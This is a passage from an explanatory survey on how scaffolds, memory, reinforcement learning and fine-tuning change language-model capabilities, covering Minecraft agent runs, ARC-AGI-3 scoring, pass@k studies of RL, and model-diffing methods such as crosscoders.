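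*MineExplorer* measured the effect of memory more directly by changing how many past images an agent could see. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 23% of tasks with one image and 41% with 20, but only 38% with 50. Older images may distract the model once the scene has changed.

Even with 20 images, hidden prerequisites remained difficult. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 78% of one-step tasks, but only 33% of two-step tasks and 12% of four-step tasks. If the steps were independent and equally hard, a 78% success rate per step would give about 60% for two steps and 36% for four. The shortfall suggests that working out what must come first is a separate difficulty, though longer tasks also had the same three-minute limit.

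### The team that finished Minecraft

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported a much longer successful run. Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026), in *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, put four agents in a randomly generated world and told them to defeat the Ender Dragon, the game's final boss. They did so after 27 hours and 14 minutes, with no human input during the run. The agents wrote 2,783 programs and died 605 times. The run cost about $520 at the model's introductory price.

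The scaffold contained no Minecraft curriculum, skill library or route to the dragon. The four agents divided the work and built their own tools. After nineteen minutes, one discovered a quirk in the crafting commands and warned the others. A function with the fix later appeared in 655 programs, including some by each agent. To find the portal to the dragon, an agent threw two magical eyes that fly towards it, recorded their paths and calculated where the lines crossed. The estimate was off by 43 metres at a distance of 1.3 kilometres.

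The agents still had a lot of help:

- **Perception:** the software library that controls the players told them exactly which blocks and creatures were nearby, even behind solid rock, and gave them access to the dragon's internal state.
- **Movement:** a plugin planned routes around obstacles.
- **Working habits:** their general instructions told them to check results, build reusable tools and record lessons in a shared memory.
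- **Difficulty:** the game ran on its Easy setting, and players who died came back to life.
- **Knowledge:** the model had learned a great deal about Minecraft and the library in pretraining.

Knowledge from pretraining was not always enough. Guides to the game explain that the dragon heals itself with crystals on top of tall pillars. The team entered the dragon's dimension after about 13 hours, but another eight hours passed before an agent pointed out the crystals and found a way to reach them. Once the team had destroyed all ten crystals, the dragon was dead within 39 minutes.

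Faldor and colleagues say this is, to their knowledge, the first fully autonomous completion of the game by agents without game-specific tools. The qualification matters because two community projects had recently reported killing the dragon. One gave a single Claude Opus 5 agent 37 high-level Minecraft tools, and the other used a fixed world on the Peaceful setting. The DeepMind result is strong evidence that a general coding agent can finish the game with little game-specific support. But it is a single run, with no comparison runs using one agent, no shared memory or an older model, so we can't tell from it how much the team, the notes or the model contributed.

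### One model, two scores

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) is better suited to separating a model's own abilities from what its scaffold adds. It introduced a set of small turn-based games with no instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. People could solve every game, while frontier models scored below 1% in March 2026.

The score measures efficiency as well as success. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that the score for a level is

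(human actions / AI actions)²

with a maximum of 1. The human figure came from the second-best of ten first-time players. A model that finishes a level with twice as many actions gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Scores near zero in March therefore didn't mean that models never completed a level.

In July, OpenAI examined why its model GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly on ARC-AGI-3 (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). The official scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. It could see its past moves and brief notes, but the scaffold also deleted the oldest messages once the history grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote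 about a sixth as much text. OpenAI gave no separate score for each change, so it is unclear which mattered more.

ARC Prize now reports two scores. With its Standard scaffold, a model carries forward only the notes that it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter keeps the hidden reasoning between calls and condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the two for a model that OpenAI released in September, at different settings for how much it reasons:

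| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the Standard scaffold, the score depends heavily on reasoning effort. With the adapter, effort makes almost no difference, partly because scores can't go above 100%. Effort plausibly matters more with the Standard scaffold because a model that loses its reasoning has to reconstruct it every turn, and more effort helps it do so or write better notes.

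The gap persisted in November. ARC Prize's *Results* lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100%, but Faisal (2026) confirms in *ARC Prize 2026* that its Astra version needed a provider adapter to reach that score. It scored 70.3% on the Standard scaffold, according to an ARC Prize figure that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted that month.

The conclusion in the title of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, is too simple. GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 38.3% even with its reasoning kept and old messages summarised, though on a different set of games. Even the lowest Standard score for GPT-6 Astra was far above any frontier model's score in March. The later models were better at the games, and the adapter let them use more of that ability.

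The adapter also differs from a scaffold that contains a strategy for a particular game. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-built scaffold, but 0% on an unfamiliar one. Much of its ability on the familiar game probably came from the people who built the scaffold. The adapter preserves what the model has worked out but contains no information about the games, so its benefit can carry over to new ones.

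OpenAI argues that the adapted setup is the more realistic test, because its models train and run with their reasoning retained. ARC Prize defends the Standard scaffold as a fair comparison between companies, and thinks a future general intelligence should be able to succeed with it. Both positions are reasonable, because the adapted score better indicates what a user of the product can expect, while the Standard score also tests whether a model can decide what it will need to remember. ARC Prize adds that the games have fixed rules and goals, so even a perfect score doesn't represent the openness of the real world.

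### Assigning a capability

To separate a model's contribution from the scaffold's, researchers need to vary both. Let S(m, s) be the score of model m with scaffold s. For models A and B, the interaction is

[S(B, full) − S(B, bare)] − [S(A, full) − S(A, bare)]

If it is zero, the scaffold adds the same amount to both models, and researchers can describe its effect without naming the model. Yuan and colleagues' results allow this calculation for two of their four models. The table shows how many of 30 agents made diamond tools:

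| Model | Planner only | Full scaffold | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 16 | 24 | +8 |
| hy4-preview | 29 | 13 | −16 |

The interaction between scaffold and model is −24 agents, meaning the effect of each on making diamond tools depends on the other. hy4-preview looks much better with the planner alone, but DeepSeek looks much better with the full scaffold. However, the scaffold reduced deaths with all four models.

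The drop for hy4-preview may reflect a change in what the agents were trying to do rather than a loss of ability. The agents set their own goals, and with the full scaffold hy4-preview agents died a third as often and earned four times as much experience per life. A removal test in an open world therefore has to check whether agents attempted a task as well as whether they succeeded.

Removal tests can also mislead when parts depend on one another. If an agent needs both its notes and a way to search them, removing either one eliminates the whole benefit. The two losses then add up to 200% of the benefit, so researchers can't divide the credit into shares. The tests can also make a part look less important than it is when other parts can take over its work. The reverse dictionary still partly worked without its conceptual subspace, so the loss from removing that subspace probably understates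 how much the model normally uses it.

Researchers can test what a memory contributes by moving it to a different model. Yuan and colleagues took the lessons and programs that DeepSeek agents had gathered over 30 days and gave them to new agents running GLM-5.3-Flash, which performs worse in this world. Seven of the nine new agents found diamonds, compared with three of nine that started with empty memories, and they averaged 19.7 deaths each instead of 25.7. The size of the benefit is uncertain because each condition had only three groups. But GLM-5.3-Flash had the same weights in both conditions, so any real difference must come from what the DeepSeek agents wrote down.

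## Whether reinforcement learning adds capabilities or brings out existing ones

Unlike notes and tools, reinforcement learning changes a model's weights. Developers rely on it to make models better at mathematics and programming. Some researchers think it mostly makes a model do reliably what the base model already did occasionally, while others think it can teach a model to solve problems the base model could not.

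### Learning from answers that a program can check

The dispute concerns reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, usually called verifiable rewards. For a maths problem, a program compares the model's final answer with the known one, and for a programming task it runs tests. It does not look at the reasoning. A common version of the method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), repeats four steps:

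1. The model writes a group of attempts at the same problem, often eight.
2. The checking program gives each attempt a reward r, which is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise.
3. The training program calculates an advantage for each attempt, A = (r − r̄)/σ, where r̄ is the average reward in the group and σ is the standard deviation.
4. It then changes the weights to make attempts with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable.

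If two of eight attempts are correct, the mean reward r̄ is 0.25 and the standard deviation σ is 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If only one is correct, its advantage is 2.65, so training reinforces a correct attempt more strongly when correct attempts are rarer.

If all eight attempts at a problem fail, the model learns nothing from them, because every reward is 0 and so the average and every advantage are also 0. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the model therefore learns least from the hardest problems, where it most needs to learn. If a model solves a problem in 1% of attempts, about 8% of groups of eight contain a success, but if it solves the problem in one of every 10,000 attempts, only about one group in 1,250 does.

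A model can still learn to solve a hard problem when its early attempts all fail, because the same weights produce its answers to every problem. Training on easier problems can raise its success rate on the hard one until some attempts succeed. Much of the disagreement is about how often this happens.

### What pass@k shows

To find out whether a base model could already solve a problem, researchers give it many attempts. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p,

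pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 1% and k = 256, pass@k is 1 − 0.99^256, or about 92%. A model that almost always fails on a single attempt will therefore usually solve the problem within 256 attempts. In practice, researchers draw n attempts, count the c correct ones, and estimate pass@k as 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. If one of four attempts is correct, three of the six possible pairs contain it, so the estimate of pass@2 is 50%.

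Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used this measure to compare models of up to 32 billion parameters before and after reinforcement learning. The tasks covered maths, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but as k rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and usually overtook them. On one maths benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. The same happened over the course of a single training run, shown here for a 7-billion-parameter model on 821 competition problems that it had not trained on:

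| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Reinforcement learning can raise a model's pass@1 while lowering its pass@256. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 2% of attempts, and training raises the first rate to 80% but lowers the second to zero. Average pass@1 rises from 2% to 40%, while pass@256 falls from 99% to 50%. Training concentrates probability on methods that have earned rewards, so a method that works only occasionally can disappear.

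Yue and colleagues also looked at which problems each model could solve. Given many attempts, the base model solved 23 of the 30 questions on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). The trained model solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the base model solved 19 of those. The base model also assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, though the researchers checked this on only two questions.

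By contrast, a distilled model, which is trained on solutions written by a stronger model, stayed well above the base model at every k.

There is stronger evidence that reinforcement learning failed to expand the range of problems these models could solve than that it narrowed that range. Yue and colleagues tested six training algorithms on the same competition problems, and three produced models that scored above the base model at pass@256, by at most 0.6 points. The clearest decline came with longer training.

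Guessing could also inflate a base model's score. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would get a given question right at least once in 256 attempts about 23% of the time, and in 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. To check, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems that the models had solved. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 school maths problems and for five of six clear cases on AIME. The programming results followed the same pattern, even though programs rarely pass a full set of tests by luck. Guessing therefore doesn't explain the main finding, although the AIME check covers very few questions.

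No fixed number of attempts k separates an ability a model has from one it lacks, because a language model gives every possible text some probability and would eventually write any solution. Suppose a solution has 20 steps and a model gets each right half the time. It solves the problem about once in a million attempts, and its pass@1,024 is about 0.1%. If training raises the success rate per step to 90%, the model solves the problem 12% of the time. One could call this amplification, since the model could already do every step, or a new capability, since in practice nobody would have seen it solve the problem before training. This skill would count as an emergent capability because the base model showed no clear signs of it, unlike a skill for which the base model already had a pass@256 of 92%.

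### New combinations of known skills

On Yue and colleagues' benchmarks, the base models already solved many problems when given many attempts (high k), so there may have been little left to learn. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, designed a task with more room for improvement. They used 25 functions that transform strings and gave them meaningless names. For example, func_16 removes repeated neighbouring letters, so "aabb" becomes "ab".

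The researchers first taught an 8-billion-parameter Llama model what each function does. They showed it the definitions, kept its correct worked solutions, and then trained it on those solutions with the definitions removed. Next, they used reinforcement learning to train the model on one set of functions and tested it on combinations of the others. For example, the model knew f and g but had to work out f(g(x)) without having practised any combination of the two.

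Reinforcement learning on single functions did little to help models combine them, with accuracy staying below 25% on two nested functions and near zero on three or more. When the training problems nested two functions, accuracy rose from 5% to around 30% on three nested functions and from 1% to 15% on four.

The gains on the hard problems also grew with k, the opposite of what Yue and colleagues found. With five nested functions, the trained model led by 4 points at pass@1 and about 25 points at pass@1,024. With one or two functions, the gap shrank as k grew, as in the earlier study. A benchmark that mixes easy and hard problems could therefore hide a real gain.

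The model's mistakes changed too. Before this training, it ignored the nesting in more than half of its answers to problems with three functions. Afterwards it never did, and most of its remaining mistakes came from applying a single function wrongly.

The new ability carried over to Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. A model that had learned the basics of Countdown solved 17% of three-number puzzles. After reinforcement learning on nested string functions, it solved 35%, although that training included no Countdown puzzles. A model without the basics failed completely, so the string training had not taught them.

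This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills, but the model did not discover the idea on its own. Its training problems contained two nested functions, and it could already solve many such problems with enough attempts. It learned to do this reliably, with other functions and at greater depth. It remained far from perfect. If it had read every nesting correctly and applied each function with 90% accuracy, it would have solved 73% of problems with three functions.

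Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, also controlled the pretraining. They trained a transformer from scratch on rules for rewriting strings, such as replacing "dff" with "b". The model then had to shrink a long string to one particular symbol, and was rewarded only for ending with the right symbol in the right format. On the harder problems, applying one rule at a time took more than the 256 tokens allowed, so the model needed shortcuts. For example, if "ae" becomes "c" and "bc" becomes "a", it can replace "bae" with "a" in a single step.

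The pretraining data contained no such shortcuts. On the two hardest of the five levels, the pretrained model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts each. After reinforcement learning, the model reliably solved problems at these levels within 16 attempts. They were harder than anything in its reinforcement learning, so it couldn't have memorised their solutions. Practising the shortcuts on easier problems enabled it to solve these harder ones.

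Abdulsalam and colleagues knew every rule, so they could classify each step as valid or invalid. Early in training, the model mostly got better at applying the original rules. Valid shortcuts began to spread after about 5,000 training iterations, and by about iteration 12,500 they outnumbered single-rule steps. The model kept reusing the shortcuts it had found, which is hard to explain by lucky guesses.

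They compared this with rejection fine-tuning, in which a model trains only on its own correct attempts. That method improved faster at first but soon levelled off. It also produced many more invalid shortcuts, because it trains on every step of a successful attempt, including mistakes that happened not to matter. GRPO compares successes with failures. If an invalid step appears in one of four successful attempts and three of four failed ones, GRPO makes it less likely, while rejection fine-tuning still trains on the success that contains it. Rejection fine-tuning had also done poorly on nested functions in the experiments of Yuan and colleagues, where it never passed 2.6% on three functions, even with the same practice problems.

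Abdulsalam and colleagues report a similar result for an existing language model with 4 billion parameters, which learned valid shortcuts for simplifying logical circuits. Within 16 attempts, it found compressed solutions that it had rarely produced in 1,024 attempts before this training. The effect is therefore not limited to models trained from scratch on an artificial language, though simplifying circuits is still a narrow task.

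Models do not learn all combinations of skills equally well. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) tracked the structure of a model's Countdown solutions during reinforcement learning. For example, (7 + 5) × (3 − 2) and 7 + (5 × (3 − 2)) both make 12, but the first splits the work evenly, while the second puts most of it on the right. The model learned to solve puzzles with more numbers than it had practised with and to use structures it had not seen. However, it mastered shallow, balanced structures before deep, lopsided ones, and its performance on right-heavy structures remained fragile. This suggests that a model learns particular ways of combining skills before, or instead of, a fully general one.

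### When knowing the parts is not enough

Other experiments suggest that models rarely learn to combine skills by practising them separately. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on pairs of mathematical skills but left out every problem that needs both. The models often scored above 69% on the individual skills, but those gains did not reliably carry over to problems that combined them. On problems that required an entirely different strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings.

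*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared training on single operations with training on sequences of them. A single operation might insert 4 at position 2 of the list [1, 2, 3], counting from 0, which gives [1, 2, 4, 3]. A sequence might start with that insertion, then delete the first item and insert 5 at position 1, which gives [2, 5, 4, 3]. Both kinds of training ran for the same number of steps.

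Training on single operations improved performance on those operations but helped little with sequences. Training on sequences improved performance on sequences and mostly preserved or improved performance on single operations. The difference was larger when a sequence mixed insertions with deletions, and largest when the model had to work on several branches and then merge the results. He et al. found the same pattern for mixed sequences in two other model families, and in a small test that required several calls to software tools.

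Part of the explanation is that errors accumulate over many steps, as they do in long sums. But He and colleagues show that the chance of failure can be even higher than this suggests, because sequences lead to situations that are rare or absent in single-step practice. Their bound is

chance of failure ≤ C × ε

where ε is the error rate in single-step practice and C measures how poorly that practice covers the situations that arise in a sequence. For a sequence of T steps in which the model can get to every step without a mistake, C is at least T. When branches merge, the model may face choices that never occur in single-step practice, so even a perfect single-step score guarantees nothing.

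In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) disagree most sharply with Yuan and colleagues. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on arithmetic modulo 11, with symbols in place of the numbers. Some problems suit working forwards because they give a starting number and a list of operations, such as "take 5, add 3, multiply by 4", which gives 32, or 10 modulo 11. Others give the result and ask for the starting number, which suits working backwards.

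Fine-tuning taught the model one method or both, using problems with two to five operations. Reinforcement learning then used problems with six to nine. The table shows accuracy on the longer problems before and after reinforcement learning:

| Methods taught first | All problems | Find the result | Find the starting number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forwards only | 57% → 58% | 97% → 99% | 11% → 11% |
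| Backwards only | 25% → 51% | 12% → 12% | 39% → 96% |
| Both | 47% → 96% | 64% → 97% | 27% → 94% |

A model that started with both methods learned which one to use and then got better at applying it, but a model that started with only one never found the other. On problems that didn't suit its method, its accuracy was 11% or 12%, close to the 9% expected from guessing among 11 symbols. Its correct answers on these problems were rewarded, but many were probably lucky guesses, with no method behind them to reinforce.

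Krishnamurthy and colleagues then chained problems so that the answer to one part appeared in the next. Reinforcement learning substantially improved the model's performance on chains of three to five parts if the fine-tuning examples included chains of two. Otherwise it made no difference, even though the model could do the individual parts. Krishnamurthy and colleagues acknowledge the tension between this result and that of Yuan and colleagues, who got a model to combine functions without any fine-tuning on combinations.

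The two results may be compatible, because reinforcement learning began with tasks of different difficulty. Yuan and colleagues started with chains of two functions, which their model sometimes got right. Krishnamurthy and colleagues started with chains of three or more parts. Without earlier examples of two-part chains, their model may have succeeded too rarely to learn anything. Giving the same model two-part chains during reinforcement learning could test this.

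A result in *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) fits this explanation. On chains of four string functions, reinforcement learning alone stayed below 3% accuracy. Supervised practice on combinations brought the model to about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to about 50%. Reinforcement learning alone had up to twice as much training text, so a smaller budget doesn't explain its failure.

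### Full solutions and primitive skills

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that whether reinforcement learning creates capabilities depends on the model's state beforehand. Qu measures that state in two ways. Full-solution support is how often the model produces a complete correct solution within a feasible number of attempts, which can be estimated with pass@k. Primitive coverage is the model's accuracy on the weakest of the smaller skills a solution requires, when told exactly which skill to apply. Qu uses the weakest skill because one unreliable step can ruin a solution. A model that performs three necessary skills with 99%, 95% and 40% accuracy has a coverage of 40%.

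The two measurements define three regimes:

| Regime | Full solutions | Primitive skills | Expected effect of reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplification | Within reach | Reliable | Pass@1 rises much more than pass@k at large k |
| Composition-limited | Rare or unseen | Reliable | Both can rise, but only if some attempts succeed |
| Acquisition-limited | Rare or unseen | Missing or unreliable | Little, until other training supplies the missing skills |

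A model could also appear to solve whole problems while failing at the skills they require. Qu treats this as a sign that the measurement is flawed. For example, the model may be using another method or have memorised the answers.

The boundaries between regimes are blurry and shift with the number of attempts that training allows. Even so, the regimes explain much of the conflicting evidence. Yue and colleagues mostly studied amplification, while Yuan and colleagues studied a composition problem in which the model had some successes to learn from.

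Qu tested the scheme on three small models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, using two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applying F and then G to 12345 gives 23451 and then 53451. Each problem combined two to four operations and included both F and G. An attempt earned a reward only if every intermediate step was right, so the models weren't rewarded for reaching the correct final answer by luck.

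Before reinforcement learning, each model had a different amount of supervised training. The table shows the percentage of new problems that it solved in one attempt, before and after reinforcement learning:

| Supervised training | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F, then 300 combinations | 0.3 → 17 | 0.1 → 23 | 0.5 → 40 |
| F and G | 0 → 0 | 0 → 48 | 0 → 0 |
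| F and G, then 100 combinations | 6 → 45 | 55 → 98 | 5 → 31 |
| F and G, then 300 combinations | 75 → 99 | 96 → 99 | 19 → 87 |

The models trained on F and G performed each operation almost perfectly, but none solved any of the combined problems in the test set, even with 64 attempts. Reinforcement learning did not improve the two Qwen models.

Gemma appeared to start from the same point but improved, perhaps because it could already solve a few of the training problems on rare occasions. According to the training logs, it had solved six of the 2,000 problems at least once in 64 attempts each before reinforcement learning began. That could be as few as six successes in 128,000 attempts, yet its accuracy on new problems rose to 48%. Qu found this explanation only after seeing the result, so it still needs to be tested separately. If it holds, extremely rare successes can be enough for reinforcement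 learning to work, and they may not show up in a model's score on test problems.

The experiment provides stronger evidence for the importance of full-solution support than for that of primitive coverage. Models that learned F and then saw 300 combinations scored almost zero on G alone, but they improved with reinforcement learning. They had evidently learned to use G only as part of a longer solution. Qu therefore does not claim that measuring the primitive skills improves on predictions made from full-solution support alone.

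Knowing the primitive skills did make that support easier to create. After 100 combinations, models that already knew both operations solved between 5% and 55% of problems, while models that knew only F still solved none. Knowing the individual operations may therefore matter mainly because a model then needs fewer examples of them combined before reinforcement learning becomes effective.

One part of the scheme is true almost by definition, since GRPO can't learn from a problem if every attempt fails. We need experiments to show how rare the first successes can be, and how much practice on solvable problems helps with unsolved ones. Six successes helped Gemma, and practice with shortcuts helped the model of Abdulsalam and colleagues on problems it had never solved. Nobody can yet predict either quantity for a natural task such as proving a theorem, where it is also unclear which skills count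 as primitive.

### What remains in dispute

Reinforcement learning can take a model beyond what its base version could do in a realistic number of attempts. In the controlled experiments with strings, models solved problems that they had not solved in about a thousand attempts before this training. But the narrower finding of Yue and colleagues still holds. Ordinary training runs on maths and programming problems, with models of up to 32 billion parameters, mostly made existing solutions more reliable.

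These positions are compatible if most of those runs offered few new combinations to learn, or few successes on the problems that required them. Cai and colleagues tested a remedy on five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For each model, they found problems at the edge of its ability and showed it about 20 solutions from a stronger model in each of three rounds, followed by reinforcement learning. Average pass@256 on three maths benchmarks rose by 9.8 points over the base models, whereas it fell by 0.5 points with ordinary reinforcement learning. The solutions came from another model, so this doesn't show that reinforcement learning invents new methods, but it suggests that a few examples can give it successes to reinforce.

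In all of the successful experiments, the model also had relevant pieces to build on, from pretraining, fine-tuning or a teacher. Reinforcement learning does not always need such a start, as programs like AlphaGo Zero showed by learning Go from random play. But every game of Go has a winner, so even two very weak players produce a reward signal. Yue and colleagues add that a language model has far more possible outputs to search, and that pretraining makes the search feasible but also keeps it close to what the model has already learned.

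The largest training runs might give a different result because they can sample many more attempts. A solution that appears once in 20,000 attempts will usually be absent from a group of eight, but it should appear about 50 times in a million. Each success can then make related problems easier. When Yue and colleagues increased the number of attempts per problem from 8 to 32, performance at large k improved slightly, but the base model still did better. They left open whether much more training would change that. Abdulsalam and colleagues cite *ProRL*, a 2025 study that argues that prolonged training can reach problems a base model fails to solve even with extensive sampling.

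The order of training may matter as well. Qu, Bansal and colleagues (2026) applied reinforcement learning directly to checkpoints from pretraining and saw gains at both small and large k. When they fine-tuned the models on worked solutions first, reinforcement learning tended only to concentrate probability on solutions the models already produced.

Outside researchers can't run the same comparison on the leading commercial models, because companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't release the base versions. None of the experiments here measured pass@k before and after training on that scale. The results from models with 1 to 32 billion parameters therefore don't establish a limit on what larger runs can add, and they can't be used to determine how much of a frontier model's ability came from reinforcement learning. Even if pass@k scores were available for frontier models, they would show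 only which problems a model can solve. Researchers would have to examine the model's internals to find out whether it uses new mechanisms or existing ones.

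## What adaptation changes inside a model

Researchers can use probes, patching and steering to study a model that has gained an ability, but these methods show only how the finished model works. Any mechanism they find might come from the latest training, or the base model might already have had it. Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* that no method can distinguish these two possibilities by examining a single checkpoint.

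In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned a small model on bad medical advice, after which it tended to play down symptoms. When they measured how much each word of one prompt influenced the answer, "headache" had the most influence. Comparing the model with the original, a method called model diffing, showed that the influence of "mild" had grown the most. Researchers could not have seen this change by examining the fine-tuned model alone.

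### What counts as explaining a change

Ciaperoni and colleagues begin by defining what needs an explanation. Let M₀, M₁, M₂ and so on be successive versions of a model, where an intervention such as fine-tuning or a new prompt turns each version into the next. Let B(M) be a measure of some behaviour of model M. A behavioural shift occurs at version t if

|B(M_t) − B(M_{t−1})| > ε

where ε is a threshold that suits the measure and the application. In their example, three versions of a medical assistant recommend urgent care in 85%, 90% and 20% of emergencies. With ε set at 10 percentage points, only the last step is a shift. An explanation of it has to involve both versions and the intervention between them. An emergent capability fits the definition as the case where B is near its floor before the intervention.

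They list ten requirements for such an explanation, three of which matter most for claims about new abilities. One is a causal test, in which researchers change the supposed cause and check that the behaviour changes with it. This test is needed because two versions of a model may differ in thousands of places, most of them irrelevant to the behaviour.

Comparing checkpoints also requires a control for ordinary drift. Any training changes a model's weights, so a difference between two checkpoints may have nothing to do with what was special about the training. As a placebo, Ciaperoni and colleagues trained a second model with identical settings on correct medical advice, so that only the quality of the advice differed.

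Researchers can also use checkpoints from the middle of training to find when each change began. An internal change can only have caused a change in behaviour if it came first. Howe's forecasts of induction relied on this order, since the attention head that reads from the previous token usually formed well before the ability.

The medical experiment meets the first two requirements reasonably well. On 93 prompts describing emergencies, the original model, a half-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, recommended urgent care 29% of the time. Training on bad advice lowered that rate by 9 to 29 percentage points (95% confidence interval), while the placebo training made no significant difference. The hidden states of the original model and the model trained on bad advice differed most at the third-to-last layer. Copying the original's hidden state at that layer into the model trained on bad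 advice raised that model's rate by 12 points, and the reverse copy lowered the original's rate by 18. The same patch at an early layer had no significant effect.

This result only loosely locates the change late in the network, because replacing a whole hidden state so close to the output also carries over almost any difference that built up in earlier layers. The experiment also compares models before and after fine-tuning, so it doesn't show when the change began.

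### One list of features for two models

A hidden state contains thousands of numbers, and subtracting one model's numbers from another's rarely gives anything a person can read. A crosscoder makes the comparison in terms of features instead. Researchers run the same text through models A and B and record the hidden states h_A and h_B at the same position. A small network then computes a single list of feature strengths, f₁, f₂ and so on, nearly all of them zero. Each feature i has one direction in model A, a_i, and another in model B, b_i. Training adjusts the network and the directions to make this quantity small:

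|h_A − Σ f_i·a_i|² + |h_B − Σ f_i·b_i|²

The same short list of active features has to reconstruct both hidden states. Some versions limit the number of active features, and others penalize large feature strengths. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, used a limit, allowing an average of 200 active features out of 131,072.

If both models represent Texas, a single feature can cover it, with a direction in each. If only A does, the feature's direction in B should shrink towards zero. Researchers therefore sort features by relative length:

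R_i = |a_i| / (|a_i| + |b_i|)

A value near 0.5 marks a shared feature, a value near 1 marks one that belongs to A, and a value near 0 marks one that belongs to B.

The sorting is less clean in practice. When Jiralerspong and Bricken compared a Llama model with a Qwen model, the 500 features most biased towards Llama had an average R of 0.89 and the 500 most biased towards Qwen averaged 0.17, so even these features kept some connection to the other model. The objective encourages this because a feature that helps to reconstruct both hidden states reduces two errors, while an exclusive feature reduces only one.

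To fix this, Jiralerspong and Bricken divided the list in advance into features for A, features for B and shared features. Each model's hidden state can use only its own features and the shared ones, so the features reserved for A have a direction of exactly zero in B. They tested this on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one model. The divided crosscoder found more of these 102 than the ordinary one, especially when it had fewer features than concepts. It also usually produced more false alarms, including shared concepts placed in an exclusive group.

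Researchers impose exclusivity on features in a divided crosscoder, so they still have to check whether the other model really lacks a given feature. Jiralerspong and Bricken did this by training a separate linear map from model A's hidden states to model B's. They used the map to translate a feature's direction, steered each model with its own version of the direction, and had another language model compare the results. If both models change in the same way, the feature is not exclusive.

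### Evidence that training reuses old mechanisms

Prakash and colleagues (2024) found that fine-tuning strengthened a circuit the base model already had for entity tracking, such as keeping track of which object is in which box. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) cite this study in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* among the work showing that fine-tuning reinforces existing mechanisms.

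More recent work asks the same question about models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, often called thinking models. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, did not take the difference between a base model and a thinking model apart. They tried to rebuild it from simple pieces, in four steps:

1. They collected the thinking model's hidden states for each sentence of its reasoning, and used a sparse autoencoder (the one-model relative of a crosscoder) to sort the sentences into 5 to 15 categories. These correspond to steps such as checking a result or setting a subgoal.
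2. For each category, they trained a steering direction in the base model. The training used places where the two models would write different next tokens, and rewarded a direction for making the base model's prediction match the thinking model's.
3. They built a hybrid in which the base model writes the text. When the two models agree on the next token, the hybrid writes it. When they disagree, the thinking model's hidden state determines the category, and the matching direction steers the base model.
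4. They measured how much of the gap in accuracy the hybrid closed: (hybrid − base) / (thinking − base).

Three of the nine pairs they tested share the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B. The table shows accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition problems:

| Thinking model | How it learned to reason | Base | Hybrid | Thinking | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | Reinforcement learning | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
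| R1-Distill | Another model's solutions | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |
| QwQ | Worked solutions, then reinforcement learning | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14% |

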